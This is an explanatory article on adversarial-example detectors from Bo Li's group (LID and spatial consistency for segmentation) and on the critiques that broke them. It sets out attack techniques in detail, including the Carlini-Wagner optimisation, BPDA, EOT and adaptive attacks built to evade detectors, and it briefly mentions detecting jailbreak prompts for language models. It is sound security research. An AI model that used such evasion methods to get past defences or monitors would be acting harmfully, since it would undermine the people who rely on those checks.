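# Bo Li's detectors for adversarial examples and the obfuscated-gradients critique

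## Before 2018: adversarial examples and the first attempts to detect them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. For example, an image classifier may label a truck as a frog after changes to the photograph's pixels that are too small for a person to see. In 2018 and 2019, the computer scientist Bo Li and her co-authors published three detectors, which are tests that flag such inputs instead of trying to classify them correctly. One works on image classifiers, one on image segmentation (where a model labels every pixel of a picture) and one on speech recognition. Each relies on the claim that adversarial examples differ from ordinary inputs in some measurable way. There was already good reason to be wary of such claims when the first of these detectors appeared.

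According to UChicago's profile page, *Bo Li*, Li received her doctorate from Vanderbilt University in 2016, was a postdoctoral researcher with Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017 and 2018, and joined the Illinois faculty in 2018. In November 2026, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's faculty list had her as Abbasi Associate Professor. Her earlier work was on attacks, and included a stop sign that she and her colleagues altered to fool image classifiers. The sign is now in the Science Museum in London. She also co-founded the security startup Virtue AI. In June 2026, Axios reported that she was joining Meta (*Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*), and in October, Gold reported that Meta was letting go of the people it had hired from the startup (*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026).

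Li co-wrote the papers on all three detectors. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) has nine authors, with Xingjun Ma first and Li second. Chaowei Xiao is the first author of the segmentation paper, and Zhuolin Yang is the first author of the speech paper.

### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

A neural network classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a final softmax step converts the logits into probabilities. During training, an algorithm computes the gradient of a loss, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient for each pixel of an input image to find which small changes would increase the error.

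The crudest version, the fast gradient sign attack, moves all pixels one step in that direction and stops. Stronger attacks take many small steps and try to keep the total change small as they go. The strongest published attack of 2017 was of this sort, and came from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner at Berkeley. As Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, set it out, the attacker solves

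minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where x is the clean input, x′ the altered one, ‖x′ − x‖² the squared Euclidean size of the change, and ℓ the attack loss:

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit, or score, for class i, and t is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The difference inside the outer bracket is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. Suppose a picture gets 9 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", and the attacker wants "dog", so the difference is 5. Gradient descent changes the pixels slightly to reduce the difference, and once it drops below 0 the classifier outputs "dog".

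The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the picture barely changes and the label never flips, while a value that is too large changes the picture more than necessary to flip the label. The attacker finds a good value by binary search. This works because the loss uses logits, which stay within a fairly narrow range. If the loss used probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, no single c would be right.

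The last symbol, κ (kappa), controls confidence. With κ = 0 the loss cannot fall below 0, so once "dog" catches up with "cat", changing the picture further does not reduce the loss. The result is a low-confidence adversarial example, which the model only just gets wrong. With κ = 10 the loss keeps falling until "dog" leads by 10, which after the softmax means odds of about 22,000 to 1 over the runner-up. This high-confidence adversarial example takes a larger change to the picture, though often still a small one. A defender who tests only at κ = 0 uses only inputs right on the decision boundary, and the first of Li's detectors later failed on inputs farther past it.

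Most of the early work used MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled undefended networks with a mean Euclidean change to the image of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image, this changes each pixel value by about 7% of the brightness range on MNIST and about 0.3% on CIFAR-10, which is less than one step on the usual 256-step scale.

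### What the attacker knows

A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and how much of the input the attacker may change. One defence that Carlini and Wagner examined can serve as an example. It blurs every image before classification, replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it.

An oblivious attack targets the classifier and ignores the blur. The blur stopped 80% of the low-confidence examples made this way from fooling the classifier. An oblivious attacker could still get through by raising κ, but had to make changes about three times as large. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Averaging over 3 × 3 squares is equivalent to adding a convolutional layer at the front of the network, so Carlini and Wagner treated the blur and classifier as a single network and ran the usual attack on it.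 The changes they needed were no larger than with no defence.

A white-box attacker knows the model and the defence in full, including all trained parameters. An adaptive attacker uses what they know about the defence to design the attack, and can do this without full knowledge. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input made to fool one network also fools another trained separately for the same task. An attacker who knows only the type of detector can therefore train a copy on other data, attack the copy, and try the results on the real detector.

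### From correcting to detecting, and how to score a detector

The first defences tried to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly. Researchers trained networks on adversarial examples, smoothed their outputs with a method called distillation, or tried to hide the gradients, but none of these defences held up well. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2017 that no defence had yet classified adversarial examples correctly, and Ma and colleagues gave this difficulty as the reason recent work had moved to detection. A detector only has to recognise that something is wrong with an input, so the system can refuse it without working out that an image labelled "frog" is really a truck.

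A typical detector computes a score for each input and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate (or true positive rate), which is the share of adversarial examples flagged, and the false alarm rate (or false positive rate), which is the share of clean inputs flagged. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under it, the AUC, summarizes the detector in one number, the chance that a random adversarial input scores above a random clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

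The AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it can hide how they perform at low false-alarm rates, which is the part of the curve that matters. For example, one detector might score 80% of adversarial inputs above every clean input but be unable to tell the other 20% from clean ones. Another might be unable to tell adversarial inputs from the oddest 20% of clean inputs, but score both above all the other clean inputs. Both detectors have an AUC of 90%. If the threshold is set to flag 1% of clean inputs, the first catches about 80% of attacks and the second catches 5%.

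Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, that rate means roughly ten false alarms for every real attack. In the first version of the ten-detector paper, from May 2017, Carlini and Wagner said that a defender would probably need a rate well below 1%, while an attacker might be content to succeed much less than half the time. They set themselves the harder goal of creating attacks that a detector could spot no better than by random guessing.

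### The 2017 study of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, taken from the first seven papers to propose such methods. Some trained a second neural network to tell adversarial inputs from natural ones. Others looked for statistical anomalies in the pixels or in the network's inner layers, or checked whether the classifier's prediction stayed the same under blurring or added randomness. Carlini and Wagner found no public code for seven of the ten, even after writing to the researchers, so they reimplemented those seven. They first ran an oblivious attack against the detectors, then a white-box attack with a loss function written for the particular defence, and, where it was informative, an attack without access to the detector's parameters.

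The detector by Metzen and colleagues is a small network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99% of adversarial examples made with simple attacks such as fast gradient sign. It caught only 81% of those made with the Carlini-Wagner attack, with false alarms on 28% of clean images, even though the attack didn't account for the detector. Carlini and Wagner found this detector very hard to train, so their copy may have been weaker than the original. That is less likely to explain the white-box result, in which the attack used knowledge of the detector to fool it and the classifier together. The mean change to the image grew only from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still invisible.

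Kernel density estimation, from Feinman and colleagues, bears more directly on Li's work, because it too looks at an input's neighbours inside the network. The idea is that an adversarial example that the classifier labels "dog" will sit in a sparse region, away from real dogs. The detector takes the output of the last hidden layer, h(x), and compares it with the outputs for all training images s that carry the same label:

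KDE(x) = average over s of exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² )

Each training image adds nearly 1 to the total if it is close to the input and nearly 0 if it is far away, where σ sets what counts as close. A low total means that few training images are close to the input, so the detector flags the input.

On CIFAR-10, the kernel density detector failed even when the attacker made no effort to evade it. It relied on adversarial examples having lower density than clean images, but in 80% of cases the adversarial example had a *higher* density than the clean image it came from. On MNIST the detector caught the oblivious attack, so Carlini and Wagner had to adapt. They added a second penalty to the attack loss that falls to zero once the altered image has at least the density of a median training image. They first found an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it until the detector let it pass.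 This succeeded, but the detector still gave some protection on MNIST, the easier dataset, because evading it raised the mean change from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice that something is wrong with the digit. The attack worked equally well for an attacker who had only 5% of the training data and none of the defender's own share.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial digits put unusual weight on the later principal components of the image, the directions in which the training data hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect and traced it to the border pixels. These are almost always exactly zero because MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, and attacks change them. An attacker can avoid the effect by confining the changes to the earlier components. The effect did not appear on CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank border. I think this is the most instructive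 of the ten cases because the measurement was sound but reflected a quirk of the dataset.

The hardest of the ten to beat was Feinman and colleagues' other method, which runs the classifier many times with dropout, switching off a random part of the network on each run, and flags inputs on which the answers disagree. It caught 75% of oblivious attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It still caught 60% when Carlini and Wagner first adapted their attack to it. They found that the problem was their own loss function. The disagreement score uses probabilities instead of logits, so no value of c worked. They replaced the loss with one that averages over many fixed random draws and pushes the classifier toward the wrong class in each. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large as before, though they were still imperceptible, and Carlini and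 Wagner called this the only defence they had not completely broken.

Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness against white-box attacks, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. These results do not prove that detection is impossible, and Carlini and Wagner thought randomisation was worth pursuing. They concluded that no known intrinsic property separated adversarial examples from natural images. Anyone who proposed such a property now had to show that it still separated the two when the attacker knew about it.

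The paper explained how to evaluate a detector. Researchers should test against strong iterative attacks, since most detectors that catch the fast gradient sign method fail against stronger attacks. They should write a differentiable function that is low when an input fools both the classifier and the detector, and show that an attack minimizing it fails. They should report false alarm rates along with detection rates, including at least the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate. They should also test on datasets besides MNIST and release their code. Carlini and Wagner admitted that much of this might seem obvious, but most of the papers they had examined followed none of it.

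Ma, Li and their colleagues cite the study in their 2018 paper as evidence that kernel density is useful for detection and, a page later, as showing that existing detectors "can be vulnerable to attack as well".

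## Early 2018: the local intrinsic dimensionality detector and the obfuscated-gradients critique

Kernel density measures how crowded an input's surroundings are. Ma and colleagues proposed instead to measure how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance, a property called local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID. In their opening example, a normal point and an adversarial point each have 50 nearby neighbours at the same average distance. The two points have the same kernel density, but their estimated LIDs differ, at about 1.5 for the normal point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

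### From ball volumes to a score

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In m dimensions, volume grows as the m-th power of the radius, so the sizes of two balls around the same point reveal the dimension:

m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

For the disc this gives ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. A dataset has no volume, so LID uses F(r), the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of the input. As the two radii approach each other, the ratio becomes r·F′(r)/F(r), and LID is the limit of this expression as r shrinks to zero. If the data lie evenly on a flat sheet, each point on it has an LID of 2, however many dimensions the surrounding space has. For real data, LID need not be a whole number.

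Nobody knows F for real images, so Ma and colleagues estimated LID from the distances r₁ to r_k between the input x and its k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) ≈ −( (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k) )⁻¹

This follows from the same growth law. If points fill an m-dimensional ball of radius r_k evenly, the share of them within distance r of the center is (r/r_k)ᵐ. The average of −ln(r/r_k) is then 1/m, and its reciprocal is m.

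With k = 4 and neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, the logarithms are −0.693, −0.357, −0.105 and 0, their mean is −0.289, and the LID is about 3.5. With neighbours at 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.0, the mean is −0.044 and the LID is about 22.6. In the second case there are almost no neighbours close to the point and then many at nearly the same distance, as happens in high-dimensional space. The LID depends only on the ratios between distances, so doubling every distance leaves it unchanged.

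### Building and testing the detector

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, but natural photographs lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions. An attacker can change all 3,072 values, so an altered image very likely ends up slightly off its original surface. Ma and colleagues expected the altered image's neighbours to come from more than one surface, which together span more dimensions than any one of them. They therefore expected adversarial examples to have a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), but offered this as an initial intuition, without a proof.

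To train a detector, Ma and colleagues took clean images in minibatches of 100. From each image they made an adversarial copy, using a known attack, and a noisy copy with random changes of the same size, because a detector should not flag harmless noise. They ran all three versions through the classifier and, at every layer, measured the distance from each version's activations to those of the clean images in the minibatch. They computed an LID score from the 20 smallest distances (30 on one dataset). The CIFAR-10 network has 26 layers by their count, so each image yields 26 scores. A logistic regression, which weights the scores and converts the total into a probability, then learned to separate the adversarial copies from the clean and noisy ones. The later layers were the most informative. Ma and colleagues acknowledged that a minibatch of 100 is too small for a stable estimate of LID,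 but it kept the amount of computation low. Detection improved further with minibatches of 1,000.

The LID detector had an AUC of 98.94% against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.77% for a detector that combined kernel density with Feinman and colleagues' dropout measure. LID did worse against the much cruder fast gradient method, with an AUC of 82.38%, but that was still about 12 points better than the older measures. An LID detector trained only on fast gradient examples reached 93.32% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which suggested to Ma and colleagues that different attacks lead to similar regions. However, they ran the attacks at default settings, so all the Carlini-Wagner examples were low-confidence (κ = 0).

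They also tried an adaptive attack. As Carlini and Wagner had done against kernel density, they added a penalty to the attack loss, this time for high LID:

minimise ‖x − x′‖² + α · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ(LID(x′)) )

Ma and colleagues searched for the best α between 0.001 and 1,000,000 and attacked 1,000 images. The attack failed against a detector that used a single layer on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images, 97.2% of SVHN house-number photographs, and 100% of MNIST digits. It failed every time against the full detector. They concluded that taking LID into account did not help the attacker.

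### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (February 2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner gave another explanation for results like this. A gradient-based attack may fail because no adversarial example exists, but it may also fail because the gradient does not point towards one. They called the second situation obfuscated gradients and described three kinds, with a way to get around each.

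Shattered gradients arise when part of the defence has no derivative or a misleading one. Guo and colleagues, for example, compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it, and compression involves rounding, which leaves gradient descent without a usable gradient. Attackers can get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They run the real compression when computing the classifier's output, but leave it out when computing the gradient. Since the compressed image looks much like the original, the gradient is only slightly wrong, and over many steps the errors matter little. If leaving out part of a defence gives too inaccurate a gradient, the attacker replaces that part with a smooth function that resembles it. Guo and colleagues' strongest image transformations had kept accuracy above 60%. Athalye and colleagues cut it to 0.5%, with changes a third the size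 of the smallest Guo and colleagues had considered.

Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. Xie and colleagues resized every image by a random amount and padded it at random, so an attacker who used one random draw got an image that fooled the classifier on that draw but often not on others. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages over draws. If t is a random transformation and f the classifier, then

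∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇f(t(x)) ]

so the attacker computes the gradient for a number of random draws and follows the mean. Xie and colleagues' own strongest attack had left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and EOT reduced this to zero.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a long loop before classifying. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce, which it finds by many steps of gradient descent. Differentiating through these steps multiplies many factors together, and the product tends to become uselessly small or large. Reparameterisation avoids the loop. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the defence leaves h(z) unchanged, and searches over z. For Defense-GAN, h is the generative network, so the attacker looks for a generated digit that resembles the original but is misclassified. The attacker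 could always find such digits, but in practice Defense-GAN's search for the closest image was imprecise and altered them, so the attack failed. Athalye and colleagues switched to BPDA and reduced accuracy to 55%.

They also listed warning signs that a defence is obfuscating gradients:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the model beat white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still fail on some inputs.
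- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient descent misses.
- Allowing larger changes does not make attacks more successful.

Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their list of five signs of obfuscated gradients might not cover every case, but many researchers came to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in a defence that adds trained noise to a network's weights and shows none of the five signs. In one of their experiments, the noise raised accuracy under a ten-step attack from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than with no noise.

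The case study in *Obfuscated Gradients* covered defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), except those with mathematical guarantees and those that did not claim white-box security. In the final version, seven of nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of them completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly. An earlier version reported that seven of eight relied on obfuscated gradients and that all seven were broken. The best-known defence that the attacks did not break was Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, which trains the network on strong adversarial examples. A network trained this way still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

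### How the LID detector fell

The LID paper was one of the seven. To lower an image's LID score, gradient descent has to change the image's distances to its k nearest neighbours. The gradient is computed with those neighbours fixed, but other images replace them as the image moves, so the best direction for the old neighbours may be wrong for the new ones. When Athalye and colleagues used gradient descent with a penalty on high LID, the resulting images either failed to fool the classifier or were caught by the detector.

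Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack had also shown one of the warning signs, because it failed 95.7% to 100% of the time with no limit on the size of the change. Without a limit, an attacker can turn a photograph of a cat into an ordinary photograph of a dog, which any useful detector has to let through. The attack had therefore got stuck, and its failure is little evidence of the detector's robustness.

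Athalye and colleagues used an oblivious attack that produced high-confidence examples, rather than repairing the adaptive one. The attack changed no pixel value by more than 0.015, or about 4 steps out of 256, and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the adversarial images as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified test images. The paper's summary table gives an accuracy of 5% at the larger limit of 0.031. A larger limit should not make the same attack less successful, so the two figures probably come from different measurements, but in both cases the classifier was almost always wrong.

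The LID detector therefore failed against an attacker who did not need to know it existed, which is a worse result than losing to an adaptive attack. The attack did not use BPDA, EOT or reparameterisation. Obfuscated gradients explain why Ma and colleagues' own test went so well, but the detector's weakness was that it missed high-confidence examples. Athalye and colleagues asked whether a high LID is a feature of adversarial examples in general or a by-product of certain attacks. Confidence may not fully explain the failure. Ma and colleagues had tested one attack that takes a fixed 50 steps and probably ends far past the decision boundary, and their detector caught it with an AUC of 99.78% after training on it.

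### The authors' side

According to *Obfuscated Gradients*, Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues directly that their classifier was "not intended as a defense". Athalye and colleagues tested the detector anyway, reasoning that readers would wonder whether it could serve as one.

The first version of the LID paper, which appeared on 8 January 2018, described the detector as robust to Carlini and Wagner's optimisation-based attack. The critique followed in February. In the second version, dated 12 March, Ma and colleagues claimed robustness only to the "normal low confidence" form of that attack, and stated that their main goal was to characterise adversarial examples, not to offer a pure defence. They left robust detection across attack variations, including variations in confidence, to future work. The revised paper still contains the adaptive attack and the conclusion that this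 attack does not make detection harder.

Ma and colleagues presented a poster at ICLR on 1 May, and their slides for the conference include a reply to the critics. They had run new experiments on CIFAR-10 with networks trained using batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. On these networks, LID separated Carlini-Wagner examples with κ = 40 from clean images with an AUC of 98.45%, almost the same as at κ = 0. This suggests that LID's weakness at high κ depends partly on the classifier. The reply included no new adaptive attack.

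### Training on high-confidence examples

The detector that Athalye and colleagues obtained from Ma and colleagues had been trained on low-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples, so an obvious fix was to train it on high-confidence ones. Lu, Chen and Yu tried this in March 2018 in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, using Ma and colleagues' networks and 1,000 test images from each dataset. They first trained a separate detector for each value of κ and tested it on examples made with that value. Then they trained one detector on all five values together. The table gives the share of Carlini-Wagner examples detected on CIFAR-10.

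| κ | Trained on the same κ | Trained on all five values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 40 | 40.4% | 41.7% |

Even with matched training, detection fell from 89% at κ = 0 to 43% at κ = 20. Training on mixed confidences did not help, and it halved the detection rate on the low-confidence examples that the detector had handled well. The drop looks milder in AUC, which fell from 99% to 83% over the same range.

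Lu and colleagues also tried an attack called EAD, which limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes as well as their squares. Against one variant, a detector trained on the same attack caught only 43% of the CIFAR-10 examples at κ = 0. They also made adversarial digits on a different network and tested them on the one the detector protected. At the highest confidence, these EAD digits reduced the MNIST classifier's accuracy to under 2%, and the detector caught about 31% of them.

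### Later uses of LID

Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper later extended the measure in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* (2022), arguing that averaging the logarithms throws away useful information. Their version, multiLID, keeps all k values of −ln(rᵢ/r_k) at each layer. With 20 neighbours and 13 layers, this gives 260 numbers per image, which they fed to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. MultiLID reached an AUC of 100% against six attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In their reimplementation, the original LID method scored 62% against the Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

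The perfect scores come from a setup much like that of 2018. Lorenz and colleagues trained and tested on one attack at a time with fixed settings, and did not run an adaptive attack. They wrote that they did not claim to have solved the problem, and that a detector would need testing against disguised attacks before real-world use. Detectors trained on one attack also did not always catch another. On ImageNet, for example, detection transferred poorly between the fast gradient method and the Carlini-Wagner attack. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) applied multiLID to recognising AI-generated pictures.

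In *CurvaLID*, Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed LID for whole text prompts and combined it with a measure of how sharply the meaning shifts from word to word. They reported catching about 99% of prompts designed to make a language model misbehave. *GradID* (2025) measures the intrinsic dimension of gradients instead of inputs, and adversarial examples score lower than natural ones, the opposite of the expected direction.

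There is little evidence on how well LID withstands adaptive attacks. *Protego* (2025), which proposes a rival detector, lists LID among methods that generalise poorly and struggle against such attacks. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) used LID and three other geometric scores on models that handle images and text together, and reported reliable detection, including under adaptive attacks. Two of them, Sarah Erfani and James Bailey, also co-wrote the 2018 LID paper. That paper's adaptive attack failed for reasons unrelated to the detector's strength, so how convincing the new result is depends on whether its attacks handled neighbours that change as the input moves.

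## Late 2018: checking spatial consistency in image segmentation

The next detector Li worked on compares overlapping parts of a single image with each other, whereas the LID detector compares an image with other images. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) built the new detector for networks that assign a class such as road, car or person to every pixel of an image.

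A single grey pixel could belong to a road, a wall or a car door, so a segmentation network has to use the surrounding pixels to label it. Cropping the image removes some of those surroundings. In an ordinary photograph, this changes few labels, mostly along the edges of objects. But an attacker tunes the perturbation to the whole image, and Xiao and colleagues suspected that it would lose some of its effect when the network processed only part of the image.

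They checked this pixel by pixel. For a given pixel, they drew K random patches containing it, segmented each patch separately, and recorded the share V[j] of patches in which the pixel received label j. They then computed the entropy:

H = −Σ V[j] · ln V[j]

The entropy is 0 if all patches agree, and 0.69 if half give one label and half another. In clean street scenes, it was high mainly at object boundaries. Adversarial images had higher entropy overall.

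### Scoring an overlap

The detector uses a cheaper version of the same idea. It picks a random patch of 512 × 512 pixels and a second one shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction, so the two share roughly 77% to 88% of their area. The network segments each patch alone, and the detector compares the two sets of labels in the overlap. If nᵢⱼ is the number of pixels with label i in the first patch and j in the second, the score for class i is its intersection over union:

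IoUᵢ = nᵢᵢ / ( Σⱼ nᵢⱼ + Σⱼ nⱼᵢ − nᵢᵢ )

The numerator counts the pixels labeled i in both patches, and the denominator counts those labeled i in at least one. The average over classes is the mean intersection over union (mIoU).

Suppose the overlap has ten pixels, and in the first patch the network labels six of them road and four car. In the second patch, it labels one of the car pixels road instead. Six pixels are road in both patches and seven in at least one, so road scores 6/7, or 0.86. Car scores 3/4, and the mIoU, the mean of the two scores, is 0.80. In an attacked image, the network might give only two road pixels and one car pixel the same label in both patches and swap the labels of the other seven. Road then scores 2/9, car scores 1/8, and the mIoU falls to 0.17.

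The detector repeats this for K pairs of patches, averages the scores, and flags the image if the average is below a threshold learned from clean images. Xiao and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest score among the clean images for one of their two datasets. For the other, they chose a threshold that at least 95% of clean images passed. That allows false alarms on up to 5% of clean images, and Carlini and Wagner had already considered 1% too high.

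### Tests on street scenes

Xiao and colleagues attacked two segmentation networks, DRN and DLA, using 500 images from each of two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K. They used two attack methods from 2017. Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) follows the gradient for all pixels that do not yet have the attacker's target label. Houdini uses a loss that combines the task's error measure with the network's confidence in its prediction. With both methods, they tried to replace the entire label map, for example with a Hello Kitty figure, a single class, or a street without cars.

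On Cityscapes, a single pair of patches gave an AUC of 91% to 98% against DAG and 92% to 97% against Houdini. With five pairs, the AUC was 100% in every setting. Results on BDD100K were nearly as good, with an AUC of at least 98% for five or more pairs. Patches of random size, from 384 to 512 pixels, worked about as well.

For comparison, they built a detector that blurs the image and measures how much the segmentation changes. It also scored 95% to 100% on Cityscapes against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. They then ran adaptive attacks on both detectors, limiting the root-mean-square change per pixel value to 0.06, or about 15 steps out of 256. They said larger changes would be very visible.

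Xiao and colleagues attacked the blurring detector by adding the blur to the network as an extra layer, as Carlini and Wagner had done in 2017. They attacked the spatial check by trying to make the network assign the attacker's labels to both the whole image and K random patches, where K was the number of patches the defender used. The table gives the AUCs they reported for Houdini attacks on DRN on Cityscapes.

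| Detector | Hello Kitty, plain | Hello Kitty, adaptive | Solid class, plain | Solid class, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, width 0.5 | 99% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Blur, width 3 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Blur, width 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 71% |
| Spatial, K = 1 | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Spatial, K = 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spatial, K = 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An AUC of 0% means that blurring changed the labels of practically every attacked image less than those of every clean one. The spatial check's AUC stayed at 100% for K = 5 and above, and Xiao and colleagues concluded that the check was robust even to an attacker with full knowledge of it.

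The solid-class columns are a reason for caution. Blurring is deterministic and has a simple gradient, yet the adaptive attack mostly failed to evade it with this target. The attack may have been weak. The scoring may also have contributed, because mIoU weights classes equally, whether they cover a few stray pixels or the whole image. An attack can therefore relabel almost every pixel consistently and still get a low score.

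### Does the randomness protect it?

Xiao and colleagues suggested that the adaptive attack failed because the attacker cannot predict which patches the detector will draw. Their procedure can produce about 630 million pairs of patches on a full-size Cityscapes image of 2048 × 1024 pixels, but patches a few pixels apart are nearly identical, so changes that work on one should usually work on the other. An attacker also does not have to predict the draw, as Athalye and colleagues had shown earlier in 2018 when they used EOT against random resizing and padding. Xiao and colleagues did not cite that work.

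How much Xiao and colleagues' own test shows depends on when the attacker draws the patches. If the attacker picks K patches once and keeps them, the attack can fit those patches and fail on others, so its failure is weak evidence of robustness. If the attacker draws new patches at every step, the changes have to work across many draws, as EOT requires. The main text does not say which method they used, but in the appendix's pseudocode the attacker draws new patches at every step, which avoids the most obvious mistake. They also ran the attack for up to about 300 steps, three times the average for the plain attack. Their result therefore deserves more weight than a test with fixed patches would.

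The attack still has problems. In the DAG version, the pseudocode cuts the patches from the clean image instead of the partly altered one. If the code did this too, the gradients from the patches would not reflect the changes made so far. The Houdini version uses the altered image, but adds gradients where it should subtract them. These may only be mistakes in the write-up, but they leave it unclear what attack Xiao and colleagues ran.

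The results also suggest that the attack was poorly optimised. With one pair of patches on Cityscapes, the detector did better against the adaptive attack than against the plain one in seven of eight settings. An attacker who knows about a detector can always use the plain attack, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well. On BDD100K, the adaptive attack did lower the AUC, from 98–99% to 89% on DRN at K = 1 when the target was a street without cars, and from 99% to 93% in one DLA setting even at K = 50.

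### Transfer between networks

Xiao and colleagues also found that their adversarial examples barely transferred between segmentation networks. They trained three copies of DRN from different random starting points and attacked each one. The attacks gave at least 96% of pixels the chosen label on the network they were made for, but rarely worked on the other copies. Adversarial examples did transfer between image classifiers with the same architecture. If attacks on segmentation networks generally transfer this poorly, an attacker without access to the network will find it harder to fool.

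The evidence for this is limited. Xiao and colleagues measured whether the second network produced the attacker's chosen label map, so an attack that ruined the segmentation in some other way would count as a failure. For most targets, they also left out the classes the networks segmented worst, which were 13 of the 19 on Cityscapes. Their comparison with classifiers used small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the difference may come partly from the images rather than the task.

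### Attacks on part of the scene

In *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019), Lis, Nakka and colleagues reran the spatial check on two other networks and got AUCs of 90% to 100% against ordinary DAG and Houdini attacks. They noted that the check needs 50 pairs of patches per image, while their own method needs one pass through the segmentation network and one through an image generator. Their attacks, like those of Xiao and colleagues, replaced the whole label map, although an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a pedestrian has to change far fewer labels.

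Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, tested attacks of this kind, which exploit a network's reliance on surroundings. They altered static parts of a street scene, such as road and buildings, so that the network would relabel nearby vehicles and people as background. On PSANet, which uses context from the whole picture, 65% of the targeted pixels took the attacker's label even when the changes were at least 100 pixels away from any vehicle or person. On an older network that uses less context, the figure was 0%.

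They then ran the spatial check with K = 50 on four networks.

| What the attacker altered | AUC of the spatial check |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 89–100% |
| One patch in the centre | 65–71% |
| All static areas | 57–61% |
| Selected static areas | 50–59% |

Their appendix gives different figures, including 82% for the central patch on one network, but the pattern is the same. In one case, they changed the static areas by no more than about 1% of the brightness range, and PSANet gave 86% of the targeted pixels the label the attacker wanted. The spatial check had an AUC of 48%, about the same as guessing. When they allowed changes of up to 18% of the range, the share of mislabelled pixels in the picture stayed at 14%, but the AUC rose to 87%. The check therefore had the most trouble with subtle attacks, unlike the LID detector, which had missed high-confidence ones.

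Nakka and Salzmann's explanation is that a local attack leaves the consistency between patches close to that of a clean image. This can happen even when most labels are wrong. On PSANet, attacking the central patch caused the network to mislabel 60% of pixels, but the detector's AUC was still only 65%. The large overlap between the compared patches may be part of the reason. A small altered region will usually fall inside both patches or neither, and the network can then make the same mistakes in both.

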